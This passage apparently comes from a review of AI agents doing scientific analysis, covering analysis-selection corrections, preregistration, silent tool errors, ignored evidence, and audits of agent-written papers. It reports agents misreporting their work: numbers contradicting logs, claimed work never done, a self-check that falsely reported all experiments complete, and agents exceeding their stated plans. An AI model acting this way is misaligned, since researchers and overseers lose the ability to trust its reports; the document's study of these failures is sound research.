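An m-value depends on which analyses it is calculated from. In the sleep example, suppose someone adds 100 analyses by agents told that sleep strongly protects the heart, and 15 of these show a drop of 1.2 points or more. Now 20 of 300 analyses are at least as extreme as the paper's, and m rises from 0.05 to 0.13. The claim no longer looks unusual, although neither the paper nor the data changed. Gunsilius and colleagues raise this objection using the example of an extremely anti-immigration persona.

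Miao and colleagues accept that an m-value has meaning only relative to a declared set, and say that researchers must publish the prompts, models and review rules that produced the set. When they rebuilt the immigration set with Codex, the new set agreed with the original on 93% of the decisions about whether a human result had m below 0.05. That is reassuring about the choice of model, but it doesn't settle which beliefs to include or how many agents should hold each one.

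The reviewers also affect which analyses are kept, and the experts' modest agreement suggests that another panel would have kept different ones. An answer can also be wrong even if most analyses support it. If most agents read the sleep survey's 99s as hours instead of refusals, the correct analysis would be in the tail of the results, and a reviewer who read only a summary might approve all the incorrect ones.

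Gao and Xiao deal with plausibility more directly. In their system, one agent lists the possible choices for a published study. A second rates each choice as valid, questionable or invalid, gives a written reason, and picks the appropriate significance test before any agent estimates an alternative. Other agents then run the approved combinations and check the code. The system produced 1,755 estimates for ten published papers, at a median cost of $56 per paper.

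In one of the ten papers, all 216 specifications gave a positive effect, as published, but the typical effect was about half the published size once the analysis dropped controls that the treatment could have influenced. In another, 78% of the informative specifications gave an effect in the opposite direction to the published one. A third paper's result stayed significant in 91 of 192 specifications, but 90 of those 91 also showed an "effect" before the treatment had happened. Something other than the treatment was therefore probably producing the result, which counting the significant specifications would not have revealed.

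Written reasons make the judgement easier to challenge, but it still depends on which model makes it. When a model from another company repeated the whole procedure, it reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers and gave the same rating to 66% of the choices that both models had listed. For one paper, it did not propose controlling for a trend that existed before the treatment, and it found that the conclusion held in 46% of specifications, compared with 10% in the original assessment. Gao and Xiao recommend combining lists of choices from several models.

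### Replaying the agent

Gunsilius and colleagues avoid the need for a set of plausible analyses. They ask how much the agent's choice depended on the result looking good, and they correct the p-value accordingly. The procedure uses the fact that an agent, unlike a person, can start again with no memory of what it found:

1. Run the code of the reported analysis on many random subsamples of the data.
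2. Separate the subsamples where the p-value is at least as low as the reported one from those where it is higher.
3. Run the agent from scratch on subsamples of both kinds, and count how often it chooses the same analysis.

If a is the share of favourable subsamples on which the agent repeats its choice, and b is the share for the others, the corrected value is

p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Suppose an agent reports p = 0.03 and repeats its choice of analysis on 60% of the favourable subsamples and 25% of the others. The corrected p-value is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.2425) = 0.07, which is no longer significant. If the agent had made that choice equally often in both groups, the p-value would have stayed at 0.03.

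In simulations, the correction brought the rate of false findings close to 5%. It also detected selection that would not have been apparent from an agent's own account. On the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, yet it chose an analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was statistically significant.

The method needs many extra runs, and it works poorly with a very open request because the agent may rarely choose the same analysis twice. It also assumes that the researcher wrote the prompt without reacting to the data. It can't correct the result of someone who ran 20 agents, or reworded the prompt 20 times, and kept the best answer.

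### Preregistration

The older remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypothesis and analysis plan before they see any results. A researcher using an agent can specify the full analysis in the prompt. The agent then has no choices to make about the analysis, so the p-value keeps its usual meaning.

Agents can still reach different conclusions when a plan fixes only some of their choices. Miao and colleagues repeated their immigration experiment with the outcome and the immigration measure fixed in advance, and agents with opposing beliefs still disagreed. In runs by Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code's verdicts changed when its estimates did not, so a plan should also fix the rule for turning estimates into a verdict. Agents also don't necessarily keep to their plans. In the neutral condition, Claude Code's plans implied about 20 models per run, but it delivered 53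 on average. Someone therefore has to compare the report with the plan, as a person did when the AFS platform switched to a more favourable fit in its study of a magnet.

Preregistration is most convincing when the data don't exist yet, as in a clinical trial. With a public dataset, a researcher can run 20 agents and then register the best analysis. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026) points out that AI-assisted analysis leaves no auditable record unless the analyst builds one. Saving full agent traces helps only if the researcher publishes the trace of every run. Held-out data offer better protection if a third party releases them after the plan is public. However, the test then uses a smaller sample, and halving the sample makes the standard error about 41% larger.

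A rigid plan can also be wrong. If the plan for the sleep survey had called only for relating blood pressure to hours of sleep, an agent that followed it exactly would have kept the 99s. A preregistered result also does not show what other defensible analyses would have found.

Researchers can address both problems by preregistering a set of analyses and cleaning the data before anyone looks at the effect. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) imposes similar rules on agents that re-examine 324 published papers. The agents that rebuild and review the data may not test the relationship between treatment and outcome. Another agent fixes the list of specifications and the significance tests before anyone estimates an alternative, and no agent may read earlier critiques of the paper. An agent can still discover that 99 means "refused", but it can't choose how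 to handle those answers based on how each option changes the result.

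## Silent errors and the use of evidence

Planning an analysis in advance doesn't guarantee that the agent will carry it out correctly or act on the result. In a chain of many steps, the hardest mistakes to repair are silent errors, which don't interrupt the work but produce a plausible, wrong result. They can start in the agent's own code or in a database it queries. An agent can also receive a correct result and then ignore it.

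### Wrong calculations that look right

In *Plausible but Wrong*, Rawat and Flek (2026) tested CMBAgent, the system that runs the analyses in Denario. They gave it 14 tasks that use CAMB, a standard program for calculating patterns in the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe. A run scored zero if it produced no usable file. Otherwise, its score was the accuracy of its settings multiplied by the accuracy of its numbers, with 1 as a perfect score. They ran each setup ten times per task, always with the model GPT-4o-mini.

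| Setup | Runs with usable output | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| One reply from the model, no agent | 9% | About 0 |
| CMBAgent without CAMB's documentation | 62% | 0.15 |
| CMBAgent with CAMB's documentation | 96% | 0.85 |

Most failures in the single replies were obvious, because the code crashed or produced no proper file. CMBAgent could retry, so it avoided many of these failures even without the documentation. But in about 47% of its runs without documentation, the settings were mostly right and the final numbers were wrong. These runs were about three quarters of those that produced a usable file, so someone who judged the system by whether its code ran would have greatly overestimated it.

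Access to the documentation fixed most of these errors, but two tasks still failed almost every time. One required the strength of a signal at each multipole. By default, CAMB multiplies each value by ℓ(ℓ+1)/2π, where ℓ is the multipole, because cosmologists usually plot the signal that way. At ℓ = 1,000 this factor is about 160,000. Most runs left out the setting that turns the scaling off, so their numbers were wrong by a factor of roughly 100,000. In the other task, the agent calculated a correct value for every multipole and then replaced them all with their average. The documentation describes CAMB's functions, but not which form of the answer a particular task needs.

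Rawat and Flek also ran CMBAgent five times on each of four research problems, in a mode where it plans the work and criticises its own steps. One problem was to use the rotation speed of the galaxy NGC 3198 to estimate the mass of the dark matter around it and how tightly that matter concentrates towards the centre. The two quantities are hard to separate, because a heavier, looser halo of dark matter can produce nearly the same rotation as a lighter, denser one. The five mass estimates differed by a factor of up to about 800, and none agreed with the published value. The published concentration is 6.8, but two runs gave a value below 2, which Rawat and Flek consider unphysical, and a third gave about 30, the highest value the analysis allowed. The output of one run mentioned the elongated shape of its plot, but none of the runs warned the user about the estimates.

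An estimate at the edge of its permitted range is a familiar warning sign, and a few lines of code could check for it. The agent that analysed the diamond defects avoided a similar mistake because the researchers had given it a physical limit to compare its results with.

Rawat and Flek unfairly fault CMBAgent for estimating the Hubble constant, the present expansion rate of the universe, from supernova data that can't determine it alone. Their own prompt asked for that estimate. The agent should still have warned the user that the number meant little, but it didn't in any of the four completed runs.

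GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so these error rates are weak evidence of how often current agents make mistakes. But the scaling mistake would be just as hard to spot in a newer model's output, and checking that the report quotes the output correctly would not reveal it.

### Information lost before it reaches the agent

An agent can write correct code and still work with incomplete data. When it queries a scientific database, the query usually passes through a wrapper, a small program that translates the agent's tool call into a request to the database's application programming interface (API), the service through which software requests records. Either the wrapper or the API can drop information and still report success.

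Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, looked for such losses in ToolUniverse, a platform that connects agents to scientific databases and software. They examined 15 resources, mostly in biology and medicine. An AI agent searched the documentation and code for likely faults and wrote test questions, which another agent tried to answer through ToolUniverse. Two of the researchers checked the results by hand and confirmed 91 silent failures in 198 test cases. Of these failures, 52 arose in the APIs, 25 in the wrappers, and 11 in the underlying databases or the agent's interpretation. The researchers couldn't determine where the other three arose.

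The most common problem was missing data or fields, with 38 cases. For example, the wrapper for a database of microbial genomes leaves out each genome's completeness and contamination scores. An agent that uses this wrapper can't exclude the low-quality genomes, and nothing in the response indicates that the scores exist.

The Electron Microscopy Data Bank (EMDB) shows how a small limit can become a false conclusion. This archive holds more than 61,000 entries, mostly three-dimensional maps of molecules, but a search through ToolUniverse returns at most 1,000. Suppose a researcher asks what share of the archive's ribosome maps are sharp enough to show fine detail. With invented numbers, the error could develop like this:

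1. The archive has 4,000 ribosome maps, and 1,300 of them (33%) are sharp enough.
2. The search returns the newest 1,000 and reports success.
3. The agent counts 700 sharp maps among them and calculates 70%.
4. The report states that 70% of the ribosome maps in the archive are sharp enough.
5. The agent chooses a method that works only with sharp maps, because it expects to lose less than a third of the data.

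The code and arithmetic are correct, and the figure in the report matches the program's output. The only sign of the error is that the search returned exactly 1,000 results. An agent could catch the error by querying the archive for the total number of matches, but only if it suspects that the search has a result limit.

Sometimes the agent misreads data that arrive intact. ChIP-Atlas, a database of where proteins attach to DNA, gives each site a score of −10 × log₁₀(q), where q is a p-value corrected for the number of sites tested. A score of 500 means q = 10⁻⁵⁰, but the agent read it as a raw count. Anyone who relied on this reading would think that a site scoring 500 had twice the count of a site scoring 250, when their q-values differ by a factor of 10²⁵.

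Singh and colleagues chose their test cases by looking for suspected faults, so the 91 failures don't mean that 46% of queries go wrong. They also used a small model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. A stronger one would probably misread fewer scores and might notice a suspiciously round number of results. But it still couldn't use a quality score that the wrapper had deleted, so many of these failures will remain until someone changes the software.

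### Results that agents leave unused

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how agents use results. It tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B in eight scientific domains, with more than 25,000 runs in total. In some domains, such as molecular simulation, the agent mostly had to follow a known procedure. In others, it had to work out something hidden, such as which metal ions a solution contained or how the resistors in a circuit were connected.

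The agents did much better with the known procedures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 built the requested surface for a catalysis simulation in every run. On the ion problems, in the harness where it performed better, its success rate was 60% when there were a few easily distinguished candidates and 28% when there were 15 or more.

To find out how the agents reached their answers, Ríos-García and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label each step in a sample of 626 traces as, for instance, a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence or a judgement about the evidence. The model then linked related steps, such as a test to its result, or a result to the hypothesis it contradicted. A program searched the linked steps for fixed patterns. A result with no link to any later judgement or hypothesis counted as ignored evidence, and one that led to a changed hypothesis counted as revision after refutation.

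Agents ignored evidence in 68% of the coded traces and revised a hypothesis after a refutation in 26%. In 53%, they stated at least one hypothesis that they never tested. They used several independent tests on the same hypothesis in only 7%.

In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a molecule from its spectra, which are measurements of how it absorbs radiation. It chose a candidate compound and simulated its spectrum. The simulation showed a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the experiment showed three. The agent wrote that the compound was wrong, but two messages later it submitted the same compound, explaining that simulations can contain errors. In another run, the agent obtained a list of 20 possible molecules that included the right one, then guessed structures one at a time without using the list.

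These examples are clear failures, but the 68% is harder to interpret. It is the share of traces in which at least one result went unused, so a trace that used 30 results and ignored one counts the same as a trace that ignored everything. The coding also treated every tool response as evidence, including routine ones that need no comment. This may be why the rate was higher for the known procedures (82%) than for the problems with something hidden (60%). Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most successful model, ignored evidence in 81% of its traces, compared with 35% for GPT-OSS-120B, but it also made more tool calls, so it had more results to leave unused.

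The 26% figure should also be read with caution, because an agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise. The differences between models are more informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the three models, revised its hypothesis after a refutation in 41% of traces, compared with 21% for GPT-4o and 13% for GPT-OSS-120B.

The labels seem reasonably reliable. Three experts checked them in 25 traces and agreed with about 96%, although accepting an existing label is easier than producing the same one independently. A deeper problem is that a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer. The model may use a result without mentioning it, or discuss a result that has no effect on what it does next.

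Another of the study's experiments avoids this problem by measuring only success. The researchers replayed either the first one or two steps of an earlier run or all but its last one or two, then let the agent continue. For the molecule and ion problems, the early steps of a successful run didn't help, and the agent improved only when it received nearly the whole solution. When it received most of a failed run instead, its success rate fell to 12% or less. The agents therefore rarely recovered from bad earlier reasoning, even though they could still run new tests.

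### How much depends on the model and how much on the harness

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that these habits come from the base model and that better harnesses alone can't correct them. Their main evidence is that the base model accounts for 41.4% of the explained variance and the harness for 1.5%.

Variance is the average squared distance of results from their mean. Suppose one model succeeds in 80% of runs with harness A and 76% with harness B, while another succeeds in 40% and 36%. The mean is 58%. The choice of model moves the result 20 points above or below the mean, and the choice of harness moves it 2 points. The model therefore contributes 20² = 400 to the variance and the harness 2² = 4, or 99% and 1% of the total.

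The real calculation works the same way but includes more factors. The researchers gave each model a separate set of questions to measure its knowledge and reasoning in each domain. They then fitted a statistical model that predicted success from these abilities, the task, the harness and the length of the tool descriptions. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variance that the statistical model explained, or 45.2% when combined with knowledge. The domain and difficulty of the task accounted for 30.1%. Reasoning ability's share was about 28 times the harness's 1.5%, but because variance is calculated from squared differences, its typical effect was only about five times as large.

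These shares also depend on which models and harnesses the researchers compared. They tested three models of very different strength, but only two simple harnesses with the same tools. In one harness, the model wrote its reasoning and tool calls as a single text, and in the other it made tool calls in a structured format. Neither had a planner, a reviewer or a store of findings. If they had compared three equally strong models and two very different harnesses, the harness's share would have been larger.

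Even the choice between these two harnesses sometimes made a large difference. GPT-OSS-120B never succeeded at the catalysis task with the single-text harness and always succeeded with the structured one. On a task that involved predicting material properties, its success rate rose from 0% to 80%. GPT-OSS-120B often produced badly formatted replies, which the researchers did not repair. The 1.5% figure doesn't show such cases because the statistical model gives each harness one average effect across all language models.

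CMBAgent's score rose from 0.15 to 0.85 with the same model once its harness could supply CAMB's documentation. A harness can therefore provide missing information and stop a model from failing over a technicality. Two basic harnesses are too few to show whether a harness can also make a model weigh evidence properly.

### Where a diagnosis goes wrong

Coded traces can show that an agent ignored a result, but not why. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) investigated this with simulated organisms whose workings they knew completely. Each had 20 invented genes that influenced one another, three outside signals and three measurable traits. One hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity, pushed at least one trait out of its healthy range.

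The agent could run up to 31 experiments, in which it could raise, lower or block genes, switch on signals and observe the traits. It then had to name the fault before it could test a treatment. All seven models tested were better at treating than at diagnosing. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both restored all 20 organisms of medium difficulty, but Opus correctly diagnosed only 55% of them and Sonnet 35%. A treatment can work without a correct diagnosis because changing one gene can compensate for a fault in another.

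Gogleva and colleagues then looked for the cause of the wrong diagnoses in 420 sessions on 60 organisms. Running too few experiments didn't explain them, since a given model's longer sessions were no more accurate than its shorter ones. A lack of available evidence didn't explain them either. The researchers simulated every possible fault and experiment and found that the permitted experiments could identify the true fault in 53 of the 60 organisms.

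For 43 organisms, the initial symptoms also fitted at least one other fault that an experiment could rule out. Only about 24% of the experiments the agents chose could separate the true fault from a rival, compared with 19% for random choices. The agents still ran at least one such experiment in 91% of sessions, usually well before giving a diagnosis, but they named the right fault in only 30% of those sessions.

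The researchers next took one saved session for each of the 43 organisms, cut it off just before the diagnosis, and asked all seven models to interpret it. Nearly all of these records came from Opus 4.6. Different versions of the question gave the models different amounts of help:

| What the model received | Correct answers, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| One decisive result, two possible faults and the result each would produce | 97% to 100% |
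| The full record, two possible faults and the results each would produce | 88% to 100% |
| The full record and two possible faults | 51% to 74% |
| The full record only | 37% to 77% |

The models easily found the decisive result in a long record if they knew what each fault predicted. When they had to work out the predictions themselves, accuracy fell sharply, and some models did little better than guessing between the two faults. They therefore seem to be missing the step of calculating what they should see if each explanation were true.

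The last row fits this account less well. Qwen 3.5 scored 77% when it had to name the fault without suggestions, but only 53% when choosing between two. With 43 records, each percentage has a margin of error of up to about 14 points, so chance could explain part of this difference, but probably not all. The models had to answer in one short reply and could not run code, so an agent that could write a simulation of the organism might do better.

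The models had a second weakness, which is likely to matter with noisy data. When the two faults predicted almost the same result, the right answer was that the experiment could not distinguish them, but the models gave that answer only 30% to 53% of the time. They usually picked the fault whose prediction was slightly closer to the observed result, treating noise as evidence.

Agents that both raised and lowered the activity of the faulty gene or signal diagnosed it correctly 71% of the time, compared with 4% for those that changed it in only one direction. This doesn't prove that testing in both directions helps, because an agent that already suspects the right gene or signal has more reason to test it thoroughly.

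Telling the agent to write down what each rival explanation predicts before it runs an experiment may not help. The accurate predictions in the replays came from the researchers' simulator, and the models were poor at making their own. Smith's agents wrote predictions before every attempt, and their programs were no better on held-out data. Having the agent calculate the predictions with code seems more promising. The agent in the quantum study did this when it wrote functions to simulate each candidate model before fitting any data.

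### What happens when the evidence changes

Whether an agent's answer depends on its data is easiest to test by changing the data. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, did this with 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in single cells. For each question, they made several versions of the data files:

- In the **unchanged** version, they shuffled the rows and renamed the samples, which should make no difference.
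- In the **withdrawn** version, they removed the evidence for the correct answer, for example by deleting a gene.
- In the **reversed** version, they edited the data to support a different answer, for example by swapping the values of two genes.

One question is which of four genes marks endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, in human tendon. The correct answer is PECAM1. When the researchers deleted PECAM1 from the data, an agent using Claude Opus 5.5 noted that the gene was missing but chose it anyway as "the only option left". When they swapped the values of PECAM1 and another gene, PAX7, the data supported PAX7, but all three Opus 5.5 runs still answered PECAM1.

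The agents ran in Claude Code or Codex, with three runs for each version of a question. The last column of the table gives the share of runs that were correct on the original data, reacted when the evidence disappeared, and followed the reversed evidence. An agent could react by changing its answer or by stating that the data did not support one.

| Model | Correct with data | Correct with no data | Followed reversed data | Met all three conditions |
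|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

Answers almost never changed on the unchanged versions, so random variation between runs can't explain these results. Haiku, the least accurate model, did best in the last column, partly because it often changed its answer without reporting that evidence was missing. If the agent must also report the missing evidence, the share falls to between 17% and 28% for every agent. With only 18 questions, the order of the models is uncertain, but the stronger models show no sign of following the data more closely.

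Keeping the original answer is sometimes sensible. PECAM1 is a well-known marker of endothelial cells, and a biologist who saw PAX7 in its place might suspect mislabelled data. But most runs that kept the original answer after a reversal never mentioned a conflict. Zhang and Li also made reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, and agents changed their answers to match these only slightly more often (67%).

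They then tested whether the agents' prior knowledge was competing with the data. For the ten questions about particular genes, they replaced every gene name with a meaningless code. The Claude agents' accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing, while their accuracy with data barely changed. The share of runs that followed reversed data rose from 58% to 93%. So the agents could analyse the data, but when they recognised the genes, they often answered from what they already knew.

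A researcher can use the same method on a real project by hiding the names of genes, countries or treatments until the analysis is finished, but the agent then can't use its knowledge to notice a value that makes no biological sense. A simpler change is to let the agent answer that the data are insufficient. When the researchers had withdrawn the evidence, agents with this option chose the original answer less than half as often as agents without it. The option didn't help with reversed data, because those data do support an answer.

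The agents' own ratings of how well the data supported their answers were also useful. Agents reported full support in only 13% of the runs where they kept the original answer after a reversal, compared with 84% of the runs where they followed the new data. A harness could send any conclusion rated below full support to a person.

This test doesn't depend on how an agent describes its reasoning, and it includes newer models than the studies of ignored evidence and wrong diagnoses. Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and the GPT-5.6 models therefore also tend to keep an answer that the data no longer support, at least on familiar biology. Nobody has repeated the coding of traces with these models, so the figures of 68% and 26% apply only to the older ones. The difficulty in working out what rival causes predict is known only for models up to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1.

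Poor reasoning doesn't always matter. When AutoOPT found its new optimization method, the proof assistant Lean checked the proof, so how the model had arrived at it didn't matter. A treatment that restores a simulated organism also works even if the diagnosis is wrong. But an agent that identifies the wrong gene as the cause will plan its next experiments around that gene, and the treatment may fail in an organism where that gene and the true cause are connected differently. Similarly, answers from memory are usually right on questions that biologists have already settled, but researchers collect new data partly to find the exceptions, and an agent that answers PECAM1 regardless of the data would miss them.

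## Tracing and checking what an agent reports

An agent can analyse its data correctly and still report the wrong number. Between the output file and the finished paper, it may round a value, copy it into a table, repeat it in the abstract and rewrite the sentence around it several times. Most readers never open the output files, so they can't tell whether a number matches the result it is meant to report.

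### Following one number

Provenance is the record of which data, code and run a reported result came from. Suppose an agent uses the sleep survey to estimate how blood pressure changes with each extra hour of sleep. It saves two results in one file, −0.62 for all adults and −1.34 for adults over 60. The agent's paper then states that, among all adults, blood pressure is 1.34 points lower for each extra hour. The code works and the number is in the file, but the paper more than doubles the estimated effect because it quotes the result for adults over 60.

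A number can also come from the wrong run. Suppose the agent drafted its paper before it discovered that 99 meant "refused", then corrected the data and ran everything again. The results file would be right, but any sentence the agent didn't update would be wrong. To find such a sentence, a checker has to know which run produced each number and which version of the data and code that run used.

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes records that would make an agent's report easier to check. The agent saves its plans before it runs the experiments, and stores each claim with its evidence and a note on whether the claim is exploratory. It may add entries to these records but not change old ones. It also lists a hash for each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A single program regenerates every reported number, table and figure without calling a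 language model, so a reader can compare the paper with fresh output.

The agent keeps these records itself, so it could leave something out. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) argues that research tools should record prompts, outputs and decisions automatically, because nobody can document 10,000 overnight experiments afterwards.

### Papers that fail an integrity check

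In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents' papers match the work behind them. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers, in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems with no time limit. For each problem, they received the original paper, its code and data, and a document stating the research direction and every condition for success. When an agent stopped, the harness restarted it to review and improve its work, for up to five rounds.

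GPT-6 Astra graded each of the 135 submissions four times, with access to the paper, code and logs. For the integrity check, it judged whether the numbers matched the logs, whether the code did what the paper described, and whether the agent had done the work it claimed. Of the 135 submissions, 21 passed this check: 11 by GPT-6 Astra, six by GPT-5.6 Sol and four by Claude Opus 5.5. No submission from the other six agents passed. Only one submission both passed the integrity check and included everything the task required, and none met all the scientists' conditions.

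Of the 114 failed submissions, 90 had a mismatch between the paper and the code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the logs, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not done. Only two presented typed-in results as computed ones. A paper fails the check if it misses a single criterion. If meeting 90% of the criteria had been enough, 31 submissions would have passed, but still none from the six weaker agents.

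Lee and colleagues read the traces of 64 runs and found that in 58 of them the agents had checked their own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but its launch script included only one. It then wrote a program to check that every experiment had finished. The program took its list of experiments from the launch script instead of the original plan, so it reported that all 41 experiments were complete, although the agent had never started four of the planned ones.

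### Real numbers in the wrong place

Audits in 2025 had already found false results in papers by AI systems. Beel, Kan and Baumgart evaluated the AI Scientist and found made-up numbers, as well as experiments that did not support the stated conclusions. MLR-Bench, a benchmark by Chen and colleagues, reported fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the cases it examined. These audits did not separate numbers an agent had invented from real numbers it had attached to the wrong experiment.

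Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) made this distinction for the papers from Into the Unknown in *Beyond fabrication*. Team members compared 256 numbers from 18 submissions with the agents' files and set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors. The files supported 158 of the remaining 211. Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run, and six did not appear as results anywhere. After the team corrected for how it had chosen the sample, misplaced numbers made up 81% of the unsupported ones.

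One paper reported a standard deviation as an error rate, and another listed the baseline's score as the new method's. A third gave a multiplier of 1.57, but the only matching number was a log entry for a running time of 1.57 seconds. The agent did not necessarily invent the six numbers without a source. Some came from earlier publications, and it may have calculated others while writing and not saved them.

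A misplaced number can do as much harm as an invented one. Crediting a baseline's score to a new method, for example, can reverse a paper's conclusion. Misplaced numbers need a different remedy, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend that agents insert values directly from clearly labelled result files instead of retyping them.

The obvious automatic test is to search the agent's files for each number in the paper. In the team's two samples, this search accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers, because most of them appear somewhere in the files. Large files contain so many values that even a wrong number usually matches one. When the researchers slightly changed reported numbers, 88% of the altered values still matched an entry.

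### A checker that compares labels

Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a checker that also tests whether a matching value has the right label. It uses no language model and works as follows:

1. Extract each number from the paper, along with the text around it. For a number in a table, use the row label, column heading and caption.
2. Collect every number in the agent's result files, along with its label and file name. Ignore the paper itself, the code and the agent's notes.
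3. Find the entries that round to the reported number, and discard any that come from bulk data.
4. Score how well the words around the reported number match the words that label each entry, and keep the highest score.
5. Repeat the scoring for ten decoys, which are slightly different numbers in the same sentence. For 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593.
6. Certify the number if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than the score of every decoy.

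If C is the set of words around the reported number and E is the set of words that label an entry, the score is

(words in both C and E) / (√(words in C or E) × √(words in C))

Suppose the passage about sleep contains 20 different words. The correct entry is labelled "all adults sleep slope", and all four words occur in the passage, so it scores 4 / (√20 × √20) = 0.20 and passes. The label for the older group, "over 60 sleep slope", shares only two words with the passage. Together, the label and the passage contain 22 different words, so the score is 2 / (√22 × √20) = 0.095, and the checker does not certify the 1.34. But a wrong label that shared three of its four words with the passage would score 0.15 and pass, so the checker can miss an error when two labels are nearly the same.

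The decoy test protects against coincidental matches. If a file contains a dense grid of similar results, almost any number will match an entry with a plausible label, so a match means little. The checker certified 18.9% of deliberately wrong values without the decoy test and 1.3% with it.

The researchers fixed these rules before anyone labelled the numbers. The checker certified 85 of the 211 reported results, and the human labels supported 78 of those (92%). After correction for the sampling, the checker certifies about 23% of the numbers in a paper.

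In a typical paper with 100 such numbers, the checker would certify 23, about 21 correctly and two wrongly, and leave 77 uncertified. In the human-labelled samples, between 57% and 72% of uncertified numbers had a proper source, so 44 to 55 of the 77 would be supported and 22 to 33 would not. An editor who treated every uncertified number as false would therefore reject more supported numbers than unsupported ones. A simple search for the values would instead miss most of the unsupported numbers, flagging only one to five of the 24 to 35 in the paper.

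A language model could help a person start on the 77. Given the same evidence as the human annotators, Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 95% of the supported numbers but also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted seven. Of the 52 numbers that both accepted, 51 were right.

Certification applies only to the link between a number and its source. A certified number may still come from a faulty experiment or from the most favorable of 20 analyses.

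### How far a verdict depends on the judge

The figure of 21 passing submissions comes from one judge, GPT-6 Astra. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second judge, Claude Opus 5.5 in another harness, apply the same criteria to 30 of the submissions. Claude passed 12 of them, whereas GPT-6 Astra had passed six. Claude passed seven that GPT-6 Astra had failed, and failed one that GPT-6 Astra had passed.

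Some of this difference may be noise. If the two judges were equally strict, eight disagreements would split at least this unevenly about 7% of the time. Opus 5.5 also graded most of the papers only once, and it isn't very consistent. When each judge graded 52 submissions four times, Lee and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra gave the same integrity verdict every time for 86.5% of them and Opus 5.5 for 69.2%. The evidence that Opus 5.5 is more lenient is stronger for individual criteria, where it recorded a failure rate 5.4 percentage points lower.

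Each judge might also favour models from its own company. GPT-6 Astra gave its own papers the best marks, but Opus 5.5 also rated OpenAI's agents highest, so self-preference probably isn't the whole explanation. Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, though the difference could be due to chance. Nobody has established which judge's marks are closer to a human expert's on the papers they disagreed about.

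Lee and colleagues compared their official judge with the scientists who had proposed the problems. The scientists read anonymous papers by three of the agents and listed the papers' faults. The judge agreed with all 41 criticisms about whether a paper had achieved its goal. Among the points its criteria covered, it agreed with 83% of the major weaknesses and 64% of the criticisms of scientific quality and impact. These figures measure how often the judge recognised faults that experts had noticed, but not how often it failed work that an expert would have accepted.

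A judge that checks only a few numbers can also give a misleading impression of the rest. GPT-6 Astra, the judge, rated the papers by Claude Opus 5.5 almost as highly for integrity as those by GPT-5.6 Sol, but the automatic checker certified 63% of the numbers in Sol's papers and only 14% in Opus's. The judge had only about 2.4 criteria per submission for tracing numbers, so it probably checked mostly the headline results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues consider this a hypothesis because they have not labelled enough of Opus's numbers by hand.

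### What different checks can see

Methods of checking differ mainly in what they compare, and each leaves some kinds of error undetected.

| Method | What it compares | Example of an error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Linked manuscript | A number with the output it links to | A wrong calculation with a working link |
| Evidence gate | The report and files with fixed conditions | A problem that no condition covers |
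| Audit of the trace | The report with the record of the run | A mistake that appears in both |
| Text-only review | The paper with itself and known facts | Code that does something else |
| Running the code | The claims with new results | A wrong interpretation of a correct result |
| Proof in Lean | Each step with the rules of logic | A formal statement that differs from the intended theorem |

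**Linked manuscripts.** In data-to-paper, the 2024 pipeline, a reader could trace a number in the manuscript back to the output and code that produced it. Anyone who wondered about the 1.34 could use such a link to see quickly that it described adults over 60. But someone has to follow the link, and the calculation behind it may be wrong. Despite such links, two of the ten data-to-paper manuscripts had fundamental mistakes, and about a fifth of the statements sampled from Kosmos were inaccurate.

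An **evidence gate** stops the agent from finishing until it has supplied certain evidence. OmniScientist's exit check, for instance, searches the scripts' output for the value of each reported number without checking its label, so it would probably accept most misplaced numbers. This may be why it almost never rejected a paper for a missing number. OmniScientist's scripts produce less output than the projects in *Into the Unknown*, so accidental matches should be rarer, but a real number from the wrong analysis would still pass. A gate that also compared labels would be stronger.

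Building checks into an agent's workflow has an advantage over telling it to check its work. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Akata, 2026) covers more than 18,000 runs on four scientific tasks. In these runs, asking an agent to verify its answer had little effect on how it checked its work, but giving it a dedicated verification tool changed its behaviour substantially.

### Agents that audit the trace

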